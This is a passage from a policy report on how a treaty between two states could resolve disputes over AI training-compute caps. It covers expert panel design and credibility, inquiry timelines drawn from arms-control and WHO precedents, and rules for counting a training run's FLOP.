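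*Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (Carraro 2019) draws on a survey and 40 interviews with people involved in the treaty bodies and the Periodic Review. A substantial majority of the respondents on the treaty bodies thought the committees gave an accurate picture of a country's record to a large extent or completely. Only half of the respondents on the Periodic Review thought the same of it. One interviewee said that if the names were removed from the reports on Finland and China, a reader could tell which country respected human rights more from the treaty bodies' reports, but not from the governments' reports.

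When she asked about pressure, the results were reversed. Most respondents thought that the Periodic Review put public pressure on governments to a large extent or completely, but only a little over a third thought this of the treaty bodies. One interviewee said that diplomats find it hard to reject a recommendation from Germany or America. Another said that a government with little commitment to human rights would treat an expert committee's report as an academic exercise and forget it after leaving the room.

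These are opinions, and some respondents were judging their own work. About 77 percent of committee members said the treaty bodies' recommendations were practical to a large extent or completely, compared with 53 percent of diplomats. Committee members may also have rated accuracy more highly than diplomats did, which would have raised that score. People who have to accept a report are probably better judges of its credibility than its writers are.

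The treaty bodies are also less separate from governments than the word "independent" suggests. Governments nominate the members and the parties to each treaty elect them, so in this report's terms they are party-nominated experts, although they serve in a personal capacity. Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts* describes how loosely governments apply the selection rules. Britain advertises the posts in newspapers, while some countries pick people close to the government, and states bargain over votes. Yet most participants consider the committees' expertise and independence satisfactory. One explanation is that a committee decides by consensus, so a member with a government's agenda has to persuade colleagues who don't share it. *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, from the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, also cites research that these experts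 keep at least some independence from the states that elect them.

So people won't necessarily dismiss a government-nominated body as partisan if nominees of many governments have to agree. A treaty between A and B alone cannot easily meet this condition, because consensus would give each side a veto.

Because people expect more of experts, experts lose more credibility when they appear political. Carraro's *The United Nations Treaty Bodies and Universal Periodic Review* (2017) concluded that politics only harmed the credibility of the treaty bodies but had some unexpected benefits in the governments' review. Carraro's *When Recommendations Collide*, which drew on 22 later interviews, similarly found that people forgive contradictions between governments, which they expect to disagree, more readily than contradictions between expert committees. One UN committee told Sweden that it should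 be able to prosecute torture however long ago it happened, while another recommended a time limit suited to the gravity of the crime. Governments can use such contradictions to follow whichever advice they prefer and to cast doubt on the committees. If two independent panels used different methods to estimate utilisation, A could exploit the difference in the same way.

When governments review one another, they are gentler with their allies, but an ally they do criticise accepts the recommendation more often than it accepts nearly identical ones from countries with weaker ties. According to an essay in Public Seminar, international criticism in general is more credible between friends and harder to obtain. If A had a close ally with its own engineers, their signature on a finding against A might persuade A's public more than a neutral professor's would, but B could not count on getting it.

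### Two inquiries into one virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had two differently composed groups examine the origin of Covid-19. The first was a joint team of 17 Chinese experts and 17 from other countries and international organisations. They worked together for four weeks in early 2021, and held two of those weeks' meetings by video while the international members were in quarantine in Wuhan. In their report, they judged transmission through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely".

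China's government accepted the report and was still citing its conclusion about the laboratory in an April 2025 white paper. Others were much less satisfied. On 30 March 2021, the day the report was published, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough and that its foreign members had difficulty getting raw data. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, issued a statement of concern. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that the team had not considered the two explanations in a balanced way.

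The team's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had accepted a mention of the laboratory hypothesis on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it. The foreign half of the team also had a credibility problem, because one of its members, Peter Daszak, ran an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

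The WHO then set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). After an open call, the WHO appointed 27 scientists from different countries, who served in a personal capacity. SAGO's first report, in June 2022, called for further investigation of the laboratory hypothesis. A footnote recorded that three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, disagreed because they saw no new evidence against the joint team's conclusion. At least one of them, the Russian scientist Vladimir Dedkov, was defending a report he had helped to write as a member of the joint team.

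SAGO's final report came out in June 2025. The group thought most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but it could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the laboratories' work and safety. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others had their names removed from the report.

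The accused state thus preferred the jointly composed team, and several of its rivals distrusted that team's report, as the calculation about A's nominee would lead one to expect. SAGO was more open about what it didn't know, which made its report harder to attack as a whitewash. But it got no closer to the missing records, and the White House had already endorsed the laboratory explanation on a website two months before SAGO reported. The comparison is imperfect because SAGO had four more years of published research to draw on, shared some members with the joint team, and reported after attitudes had hardened. Still, it suggests that a more independent group cannot persuade people who suspect that the missing data would change the answer.

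### Who inspects whom

Past treaties show which arrangements governments have been willing to sign. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and an institution supplied the inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with more parties, an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time.

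Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat produces findings that are harder to dismiss as political. That is plausible, but their percentages don't test it, because they record only what governments chose, not whether anyone believed the inspectors or whether the treaties worked. Coordination is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Two states need one set of arrangements for inspecting each other, while forty states would need 780, one for each pair. Two states might also not want to pay for a new organisation. The percentages also concern people who collect evidence, who may need different qualities from people who interpret it in a dispute.

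Even so, the 95 percent figure is a reason for caution in designing an agreement between A and B alone. Rival powers have rarely let outsiders do inspections and have usually preferred to believe their own people. A neutral panel would have to persuade governments that are used to doing without one.

### Who is left to ask about AI

Relatively few people can judge whether a large training run reached 39 or 45 percent utilisation, because few have worked on one. Most who have learned the job at the companies that train the largest models. Academics are not clearly separate from these companies, since industry funds much AI research, as Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An engineer who has never worked for A's developer may still have a grant from it, have former students there, or hope for a job there.

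Pay makes the shortage worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and those of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Even the lowest-paid engineer in that range earns almost four times as much as the highest-paid inspector. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. If an AI inspectorate paid similar salaries, both its staff and outsiders would know that the staff could earn several times as much working for a developer.

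A panel formed for one case is easier to pay well. A treaty secretariat could probably afford to pay five people at a rate of $500,000 a year for three months, or $125,000 each, but not a permanent staff of several hundred at the same rate. However, the panel's members would return to industry afterwards, so B might wonder whether they had been careful not to offend a future employer. Paying them well for three months wouldn't remove that suspicion.

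Audiences also disagree about which ties are disqualifying. A campaign group may worry most about money from developers. A's government may accept an engineer from one of A's own developers but refuse anyone who has worked for B's defence ministry. An appointing authority that screened out both kinds of tie would have very few candidates left. Existing bodies draw on the same people. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the UN's new panel on AI and also sits on the EU's. A government that distrusted him would have a reason to doubt both panels.

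### Forty names at the United Nations

The choice of experts can easily become a dispute of its own, as the UN's appointments to its AI panel show. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus. The panel writes annual assessments of the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It has no role in verification and does not judge any country's conduct.

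The selection looked much like the open procedures recommended for independent panels. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, giving "due consideration to nominations from Member States". Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. No country may have more than two members.

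The United States asked for a recorded vote when the proposed experts came before the UN General Assembly in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States objected to the panel's existence, which it called an overreach of the UN's mandate, so no choice of experts could have met its objection. Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned that an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest.

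Ukraine's concern was only about perceived bias, because the panel had not yet written anything. The expert had the same formal duty of independence as the other 39 members and would have been one voice among 40 on a subject far removed from the war. If a nomination can lose a government's vote under those conditions, B would surely object to an expert from A's side on a panel of three that was about to rule on A's conduct. An appointing authority could reduce the problem by keeping governments out of the nominations, but a government that had nominated nobody might then feel less obliged to listen to the panel.

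Governments had argued about this when they designed the panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some way to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

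That last result may be defensible, because a panel on AI without anyone from the companies would miss much of what happens inside them, and four people cannot easily control a panel of forty. But in a dispute about one company's training run, a current employee of that company would be unacceptable, and an employee of its main competitor would be little better.

### Disclosure, waiting periods, reasons and dissent

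Most proposals for making experts credible begin with disclosure of their ties. Disclosure lets A and B object before the work starts, and it spares a panel the embarrassment of having the press reveal a connection first. It is less useful against bias that an expert hasn't noticed. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* summarises surveys in which forensic evaluators saw bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves, and believed that willpower and introspection could correct it. Candidates who disclose their ties may likewise sincerely believe that those ties don't affect them.

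The appointing authority also cannot tell from disclosure which ties are serious. Given the WTO's hormones ruling, the disclosure form for A's training run should cover the methods a candidate has supported as well as their employers, including whether the candidate has published an argument for B's way of estimating utilisation.

A stricter rule would exclude people with current ties. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that the UN bar from its main expert committee anyone who works for a government or company or receives substantial consulting fees from one. Former employees could serve, and each specialist working group could include up to three people with industry ties. These exceptions keep recent knowledge available, but an engineer could leave A's developer and join the committee days later, perhaps still owning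 shares in the company.

A waiting period before service would deal with that, but the panel would lose some current knowledge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so after a two-year wait an engineer might know little about the hardware and software in the disputed run. Six months, together with a requirement to sell any shares, might be a reasonable compromise for most of the panel. A waiting period after service is easier to justify, because the panel loses no expertise and there is less reason to suspect that a member was trying to impress a future employer. Someone would have to compensate members for the lost salary, though, and at these rates that could cost more than the investigation.

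Publishing the reasoning helps most with outside scientists, who can repeat a panel's calculations more easily than they can judge its character. The report should list which evidence each expert considered most important and which they set aside, since Otzipka and Volbert found that their groups differed in this and not in their ratings. If A's logs are secret, the panel could publish its method, test it on an unclassified run, and let a few specialists cleared by both states check the real data. Other scientists would still have to take the inputs on trust.

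Asking experts to reason in a more structured way may help less than hoped. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants had to list the evidence in a table and mark whether each item fitted each of three explanations. This made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they emphasised. Hiding which side an expert is working for would be a better defence against the effect that Murrie and Boccaccini found. A secretariat could mix samples of A's logs with logs from other clusters, remove the names, and have engineers estimate utilisation for all of them. It could include some clusters whose utilisation was already known, which would show both states how accurate each engineer was. An experienced engineer might still recognise A's cluster from its size or network, so the samples would have to be small.

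Of the remedies, recorded dissent has the most mixed effects. Morse and colleagues wanted the UN panel's report to include all credible positions. Under their proposal, any government on a supervising council could add a footnote of disagreement, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. A footnote is an easy way to keep a government involved without letting it rewrite the science. A dissent also shows outside readers that the experts did not trade away an awkward conclusion, which the foreign members of the joint Covid team appear to have done.

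But consensus seems to be part of what makes the UN's human rights committees credible, because it forces members to drop claims that only their own governments would support. A right to dissent lets members put those claims back into the report. A's government could then quote its own nominee's footnote and ignore the rest of the report, and if every dissent followed nationality, B would conclude that the science had never mattered. The rules could require a dissenting expert to identify the disputed step in the calculation, give an alternative figure and state what evidence would change their mind. An engineer who thought the panel had misread the six-hour gap in A's logs could do this in a page, but one who was following instructions would find it harder. The other experts could also publish a reply beside the dissent.

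## How fast each design can report

A finding that convinces everyone could still come too late to prevent a breach. Once A has finished its run, it has the trained model, a set of files that it can copy and hide. The compliance body could still order A to delete the model, punish A or restrict its next run. If B complains while the chips are still running, the experts may have only a few weeks to report.

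### How long a training run lasts

The largest models whose training times are known typically took about 90 days to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, lists 89 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 90 for xAI's Grok 3, 95 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The newest of these, Grok 3, dates from February 2025, so current training runs may differ in length.

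Future training runs may well be longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs would reach that length around 2027, give or take about two years.

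The experts' deadline depends on when a run crosses the compute limit, which can happen well before the run ends. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI's chips worked at a steady rate, the run passed 10^26 FLOP on about day 26. Larger clusters reach a fixed limit sooner, so experts could have less time even as runs get longer.

A's cluster is smaller. At the 45 percent utilisation that B alleges, it performs about 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP a day and crosses the limit on day 86. At A's figure of 35 percent, it never crosses the limit. If B complains on day 30, the experts have about 56 days to report before the alleged breach.

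They could start sooner if monitoring began before the run. Denain and Wu point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that the final run follows a long process in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. An inspectorate that followed this work could have A's logging methods agreed before day 1.

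### Where the time goes

Before the experts can report a finding on B's complaint, someone has to choose them, agree terms with them, get them access to the evidence, and give them time to measure and deliberate.

An ad hoc panel recruited from scratch is slow to set up, because choosing members takes time and so does negotiating their pay, confidentiality and scope. It may then deliberate quickly, because three engineers who take no instructions don't have to consult anyone else. A list of vetted candidates and a standard contract would remove most of the initial delay.

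Governments can name delegates before any dispute arises, so selection adds almost no delay. A's own engineers may also have access already, though B's would need A's permission like any outsider. The risk is delay or deadlock at the end. Waiting for Moscow apparently delayed the 1958 Geneva talks by several weeks, and the 1959 talks produced no agreed finding.

A secretariat that draws a team from a list of party nominees avoids much of that risk and still saves time on recruitment. A standing panel such as the EU's also saves this time if its members are available. Embedded assessors save the most time on access and measurement because they are already on site when the run starts. Incomplete records will slow measurement under any of these designs.

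### What treaties promise

The times below come from treaty texts and MIRI's draft. None of them is a record of what happened.

| Arrangement | Promised times | Steps without a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | 15 days for the Joint Commission; 15 for ministers, the Advisory Board or both; 5 to consider the board's opinion | Extensions agreed by consensus |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 36 hours to acknowledge a concern; 5 days to clarify it; 24 hours to open a site after the Council approves an inspection | The Council's decision; the inspectors' report |
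| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | At least 12 hours' notice; access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country; up to 84 hours of inspection; a preliminary report within 72 hours of their return | Travel; an extension agreed with the inspected state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, expert group | 10 days for the accused state to answer | The group's report |
| Environmental Modification Convention | One month to convene the experts | Their summary of findings |

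The Iran deal gave the board 15 days for an opinion, which looks short because the two sides might also have to find its third member in that time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, says people expected the board to look into technical matters. But the procedure could stop long before the board met. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* notes that the deal set no limit on the number or length of extensions. When the European parties used the mechanism on 14 January 2020, the first 15-day stage was extended on 23 January and then extended indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes.

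MIRI's deadlines are tight on purpose. Scher and colleagues give a state five days to clarify a concern, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and think even that may prove too long. They hope rulings will come fast enough for states to wait for them before resorting to sabotage or military strikes. But the 24 hours for access start only when the Council approves an inspection, and that approval has no deadline and needs A's consent.

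The timetable for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is more credible on paper because nobody has to approve the inspection. The limits in the Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* add up to about 12 days from notice to preliminary report, plus travel. A draft final report is due within 20 days of the inspection. On that schedule, B's complaint on day 30 would produce a first finding by about day 45.

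The Chemical Weapons Convention's slower procedure would be much less useful to B. Under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the council can have a group of experts study the available evidence if the accused state's answer is inadequate. The experts come from the convention's own staff, or from elsewhere if the staff lack the skills. If the doubt remains after 60 days, which for B would be day 90, the accuser can ask for a special session of all the parties.

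The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) trains to carry out challenge inspections, but its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, so the timetable remains untested in practice. States have instead requested ad hoc missions to countries including Syria, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

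The same document suggests that a real inspection might start late. By the end of May 2025, after 28 years to prepare, 51 of the 193 parties had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, 20 had supplied no usable information on visas, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for the inspectors to use. Each of these small gaps could delay an inspection by a day or more.

A state's delay in making an accusation can hold up a report longer than a slow inspection does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing patterns should trigger an inspection automatically. If a meter reading on day 10 could open the inquiry, B would not have to spend three weeks deciding whether to accuse A.

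### What inquiries have achieved

| Case | Choosing the experts | Agreeing terms and getting access | Work after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission to Syria, Khan al-Assal attack, 2013 | Under a week for its head | About 5 months | Nearly 4 months to the final report |
| UN mission to Syria, Ghouta attack, 2013 | None; the team was in Damascus | 5 days | 3 weeks |
| Joint Covid-19 team, 2020–21 | Part of the talks on terms | About 8 months from the governments' request to arrival | 2½ months |
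| WTO hormones dispute, 2005–06 | 4 months | Little; the scientists used documents | 6 months to the hearing |
| Baglihar dam, 2005–07 | 4 months | Not separate from the work | 21 months |
| OpenAI investigation, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 4 weeks from agreement to publication |
| Geneva talks, 1958 | Governments named delegates beforehand | None; they used existing data | 7 weeks |
| Geneva talks, 1959 | Governments named delegates beforehand | None; they used existing data | 3½ weeks, with no agreed finding |
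| Kyoto review of Greece, 2007–08 | Done for a routine review | Part of the routine | 8 months from visit to report, then 4 to the ruling |
| Russia's first continental-shelf claim, 2001–02 | None; the body was permanent | None | 6 months |
| Russia's revised Arctic claim, 2015–23 | None; the body was permanent | None | 7½ years |

The UN's Syria mission comes closest to separating the time needed to choose experts from the time needed to gain access. On 20 March 2013 Syria's government asked the UN to investigate a chemical attack at Khan al-Assal the day before, which it blamed on rebels. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced a mission the next day and named its head, the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, within a week. By early April an advance team was waiting in Cyprus.

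The mission waited for months because Syria wanted it to examine only Khan al-Assal, while Ban also wanted it to look into allegations against the government. The two sides reached an agreement at the end of July, and the inspectors arrived in Damascus on 18 August, 150 days after Ban had announced the mission. Finding qualified people took very little of that time.

Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The inspectors were already in the city with their equipment. On 25 August Syria agreed to let them visit, and they reached the first site the next day. Their report went to the Security Council on 16 September, 26 days after the attack (United Nations, 2013). The same experts, dealing with the same government, had needed five months to enter the country.

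Late access also weakened the evidence. The mission's final report of 12 December found "clear and convincing evidence" of chemical weapons use in Ghouta, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). But the inspectors never reached Khan al-Assal, so they had no samples of their own from there and relied mostly on other people's information. If A delayed a panel for five months, the logs might survive better than sarin does in soil, but someone could have edited them in that time.

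The joint Covid-19 team had a similar delay. Governments asked the WHO in May 2020 to investigate the origin of the virus, and the international members reached Wuhan in January 2021. They published their report 75 days later. The talks before the visit settled both who would go and what they could do, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from choosing the team. But China's control over entry clearly caused a large part of it.

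The other cases show that choosing experts can cause serious delay when access is easier. The WTO adjudicators took 119 days to appoint six scientists, who then worked mainly from documents. In the later dispute over the Kishenganga and Ratle plants, India and Pakistan waited six years for any appointment because they disagreed about which body should hear the case. At Baglihar, where both states took part throughout, the expert's work took five times as long as appointing him.

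Gaining access therefore took most of the time where an accused government held the evidence and had reasons to keep outsiders away. That was true in Syria and probably in Wuhan, and it would be true of A. The cases are few and differ in many ways besides how the experts were chosen, but a treaty that perfected its appointment rules and left access to negotiation would probably shorten only the smaller delay.

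A permanent body can take longer to report when cases queue up. Governments nominate and elect the 21 members of the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, which advises on how far a coastal state's rights to the seabed extend beyond 200 nautical miles. Russia made the first submission in December 2001, and the Commission responded in June 2002, mostly by asking for more data. Dozens of other states then filed before a deadline in May 2009, and some were still waiting for recommendations fifteen years later.

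The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf took from August 2015 to February 2023 to review Russia's revised Arctic claim. Part of the delay came from the queue of other claims, and part from Russia enlarging its claim in 2021 and the pandemic interrupting the Commission's meetings. The members also serve part-time, and each depends on the nominating government to pay their expenses. An AI body that handled only disputes over runs near 10^26 FLOP might have few cases, but one that also reviewed every declaration could soon have a backlog unless it put complaints about active runs first.

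### A complaint on day 30

The next table applies each design to A's run. All durations are assumptions and are given in days. Access takes a week in every design except the one with assessors already on site, so the differences come mostly from the choice of experts and the arrangements made beforehand.

| Assumed days | Panel recruited from nothing | Panel from a vetted list | Delegates of A and B | Team from a list of party nominees | Standing panel with assessors on site |
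|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experts | 45 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Agreeing terms | 14 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Getting access | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Measuring | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Deliberating | 10 | 10 | 20, if they agree | 10 | 14 |
| Finding arrives | Day 120 | Day 68 | Day 82, or never | Day 68 | Day 53 |

The panel recruited from scratch reports a month after the run ends, even assuming 45 days for recruitment, which is optimistic compared with the hormones dispute. It would not report by day 86 even if A granted access immediately. Delegates might report just in time, but only if A's delegates were willing to sign a finding against their own government, or B's delegates were willing to sign one that cleared A.

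The two lists give the same result because the time saved comes from having vetted people and a standard contract ready, whoever nominated them. A state that prefers independent experts can therefore get an answer just as quickly, as long as it pays for the list in advance.

Both lists leave 18 days to spare before the limit. If A took 26 days to hand over its logs instead of seven, neither team would report in time. The standing panel could still report in time after a longer delay, but A would have had to admit the assessors before anyone accused it.

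### Buying time

The treaty can also move the deadline, most directly by making A pause. B would probably want the pause to start on day 30, but even on B's figures, A's run stays within the limit until the end of day 85. The compliance body could let the run continue until then and require a pause only if no finding had arrived. With either list, the experts would report on day 68, so A might never have to pause.

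This works because A and B disagree about a rate, so B's accusation determines the earliest date the breach could occur. It would not work if B alleged that A had thousands of undeclared chips, or that the model was already dangerous. In those cases waiting could do harm, and the compliance body would have to decide whether to order a halt with little evidence.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, provides for halts in two situations, but neither quite fits A's case. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, and a state that discovers a run above the permitted size has to stop it. The draft does not provide for a pause while experts work out whether a run is too large. The United States or China could also veto a pause, so a treaty between A and B would do better to make the pause start automatically a set time after the complaint.

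A duty to preserve evidence would burden A much less. From the moment of the complaint, A would have to keep its logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training so that it can resume after a failure. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for physical sites. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the accused state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could ask for the checkpoints themselves.

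Checkpoints would also give the compliance body a possible remedy if the finding came late. If the experts reported on day 95 that A had crossed the limit on day 86, the body could tell A to return to its day 85 checkpoint and delete everything after it. That would undo the breach only if A had kept no hidden copy, which the experts might be unable to prove.

An interim finding could spare A a pause. If the engineers were confident by day 60 that utilisation was between 36 and 42 percent, A could finish the run, because even 42 percent would keep it under the limit. If their range was 39 to 46 percent, A would still have to pause on day 85 while they continued working. An early estimate may be wrong, and the engineers may be reluctant to withdraw it, so they should give a range wide enough that better data is unlikely to contradict it.

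The compliance body could also discourage delay by using Kyoto's cautious estimates when evidence is late. For example, if A had not handed over its logs by day 60, the body could assume 45 percent utilisation until it received them.

A bears the cost of any halt even if B's complaint is false. If each chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, A's 30,000 chips cost $1.8 million a day, and a halt from day 30 to day 68 wastes about $68 million. Waiting for the panel recruited from nothing means a pause from day 85 to day 120, which wastes about $63 million. A could reduce the loss by giving the chips other permitted work, but the pause would then be harder to verify than if the cluster were idle.

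Rent may be the smaller part of the cost if a competitor releases its model while A waits. That competitor might be one of B's own developers, so B would have a motive to complain even without much evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council reviews whether an accuser abused its right to an inspection and considers charging it some of the cost. An AI treaty could require B to deposit part of the estimated loss before an automatic pause took effect, and B would get the money back if its complaint was reasonable, even if mistaken. The deposit would have to be modest. States have gone almost thirty years without requesting a chemical weapons challenge inspection, and a $68 million bill would give B one more reason not to complain.

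## Disputes about training runs: what experts can establish

Even trusted and quick experts need a question they can answer from the evidence. B could accuse A of using more computation than the agreement allows, of training a model on machines that A said were doing other work, or of carrying out a different run from the one it declared. Each accusation requires different evidence. Disputes about quantity have the best-documented precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about the size of nuclear tests before they measured two of them together.

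### Two ways to count operations

An engineer can estimate the size of a run from the chips or from the model. The chip method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the utilisation. A's 30,000 chips ran for 90 days. Each has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the European Commission's (2025) figure for Nvidia's H100 chip. This is slightly less than the 10^15 that A and B started from. At full speed the cluster would have reached 2.31 × 10^26 FLOP. At A's 35 percent utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10^25. B has raised its estimate from 45 to 50 percent, which gives 1.15 × 10^26. The run exceeds the cap of 10^26 if utilisation is above 43.3 percent.

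Both claims are plausible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation for language models between 20 and 60 percent.

The model method does without utilisation. For each token of text, the training software runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how to correct the parameters, which takes about four. So

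C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose A's model has 600 billion parameters. A's total then implies that the model read 22.4 trillion tokens and B's that it read 32 trillion, while the cap corresponds to 27.8 trillion. The argument about idle chips has become an argument about how much text went in, which a panel could check against the data files and the step counts in the logs.

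The formula suits standard dense models, which use every parameter in every calculation. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, P should include only the active ones. Very long documents add computation that the formula ignores, though usually not much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25.

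The chip and model methods agree less well with each other. Erben and colleagues report that they differ by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models, and warn that the gap can reach a factor of 2. A's and B's totals also differ by a factor of 1.4, which could happen even if both states counted competently, one using tokens and the other chips. A panel with A's own records should make more accurate estimates than outsiders working from published figures. It would need utilisation logs for all 90 days for the chip method, and the model's design and a token count for the model method.

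Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and regulators to average them. If the two methods gave A's and B's figures, the geometric mean recommended in their main text would put A's run at 9.7 × 10^25, and the harmonic mean recommended in their annex would put it at 9.5 × 10^25. Either average would clear A without showing which estimate was wrong. A panel would learn more by finding out why the estimates differ.

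### Which operations count

A and B could also disagree about counting items other than post-training. Under the EU's official counting rules, in an annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer near the AI Act's threshold should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues, who advised the EU on the same subject, would count some items differently.

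| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the final model's parameters | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material that a model writes) | Count, including samples the developer throws away | Leave out if other developers could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out |
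| Joining several finished models into a mixture of experts | Add up the training of all of them | Count only the largest |

If ten models of 10^25 FLOP each went into a mixture of experts, the last row alone would change the total tenfold. Synthetic data can matter even more. When DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero, working out each move in the practice games took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so the practice used over 500 times as much compute as the learning. Erben and colleagues would count the practice here, because the games depended on the program's skill at that moment and would have been of little use to another model.

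The same reasoning covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and is adjusted towards the attempts that scored well. Erben and colleagues would count the attempts, but they admit they know little about how leading companies do this, except that it took a significant share of the computation at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. By contrast, one common way of tuning a model to people's preferences added about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to an open model that had already used about 4 × 10^25, which is too small an addition for a panel to need to argue about.

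The number format used in training can double the total count of operations. A chip does roughly twice as many operations a second when each number takes up 8 bits instead of 16, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. If A trained entirely in 8-bit numbers, the run would cross the cap at about 22 percent utilisation. Where a chip has mixed formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest format throughout, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. Under a reporting rule, the overestimate would mean some paperwork for a developer, but under a cap it would put A in breach even at 35 percent utilisation.

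Software failures matter less, but they could still decide a close case. At 45 percent utilisation, A's run comes to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If the run crashed on day 40 and A restarted it from a copy saved on day 35, five days of work, or 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would have contributed nothing to the final model. Without those days, the total is 9.8 × 10^25. The Commission's general rule seems to exclude them, though its annex does not mention restarts. An arms control agreement might count them, because B cannot easily tell a failed run from one that A has set aside.

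A and B could both be right about utilisation. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, and the Commission does not count the repeated calculations. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips carry out eight operations per parameter per token, of which six count. A would truthfully report 35 percent, sensors on the chips would correctly show about 47 percent, and the cap lies between the two.

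The EU's rules are also too loose for a cap. The Commission accepts an estimate the developer believes is accurate within 30 percent, so A could declare 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 1.05 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the run. If A's figure covered only 80 percent of its work, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues point out that compute thresholds operate on tenfold differences, and their tolerance is reasonable for deciding who has to file a report.

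A panel could give the compliance body an itemised account showing how each rule would change the total, and leave the choice of rules to the agreement.

### A 41 percent chance of a breach

Suppose that the agreement settles every counting rule, and the panel estimates A's utilisation at 42 percent with a standard error of 6 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true figure lies above 43.3 percent is

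1 − Φ((43.3 − 42) / 6) ≈ 0.41,

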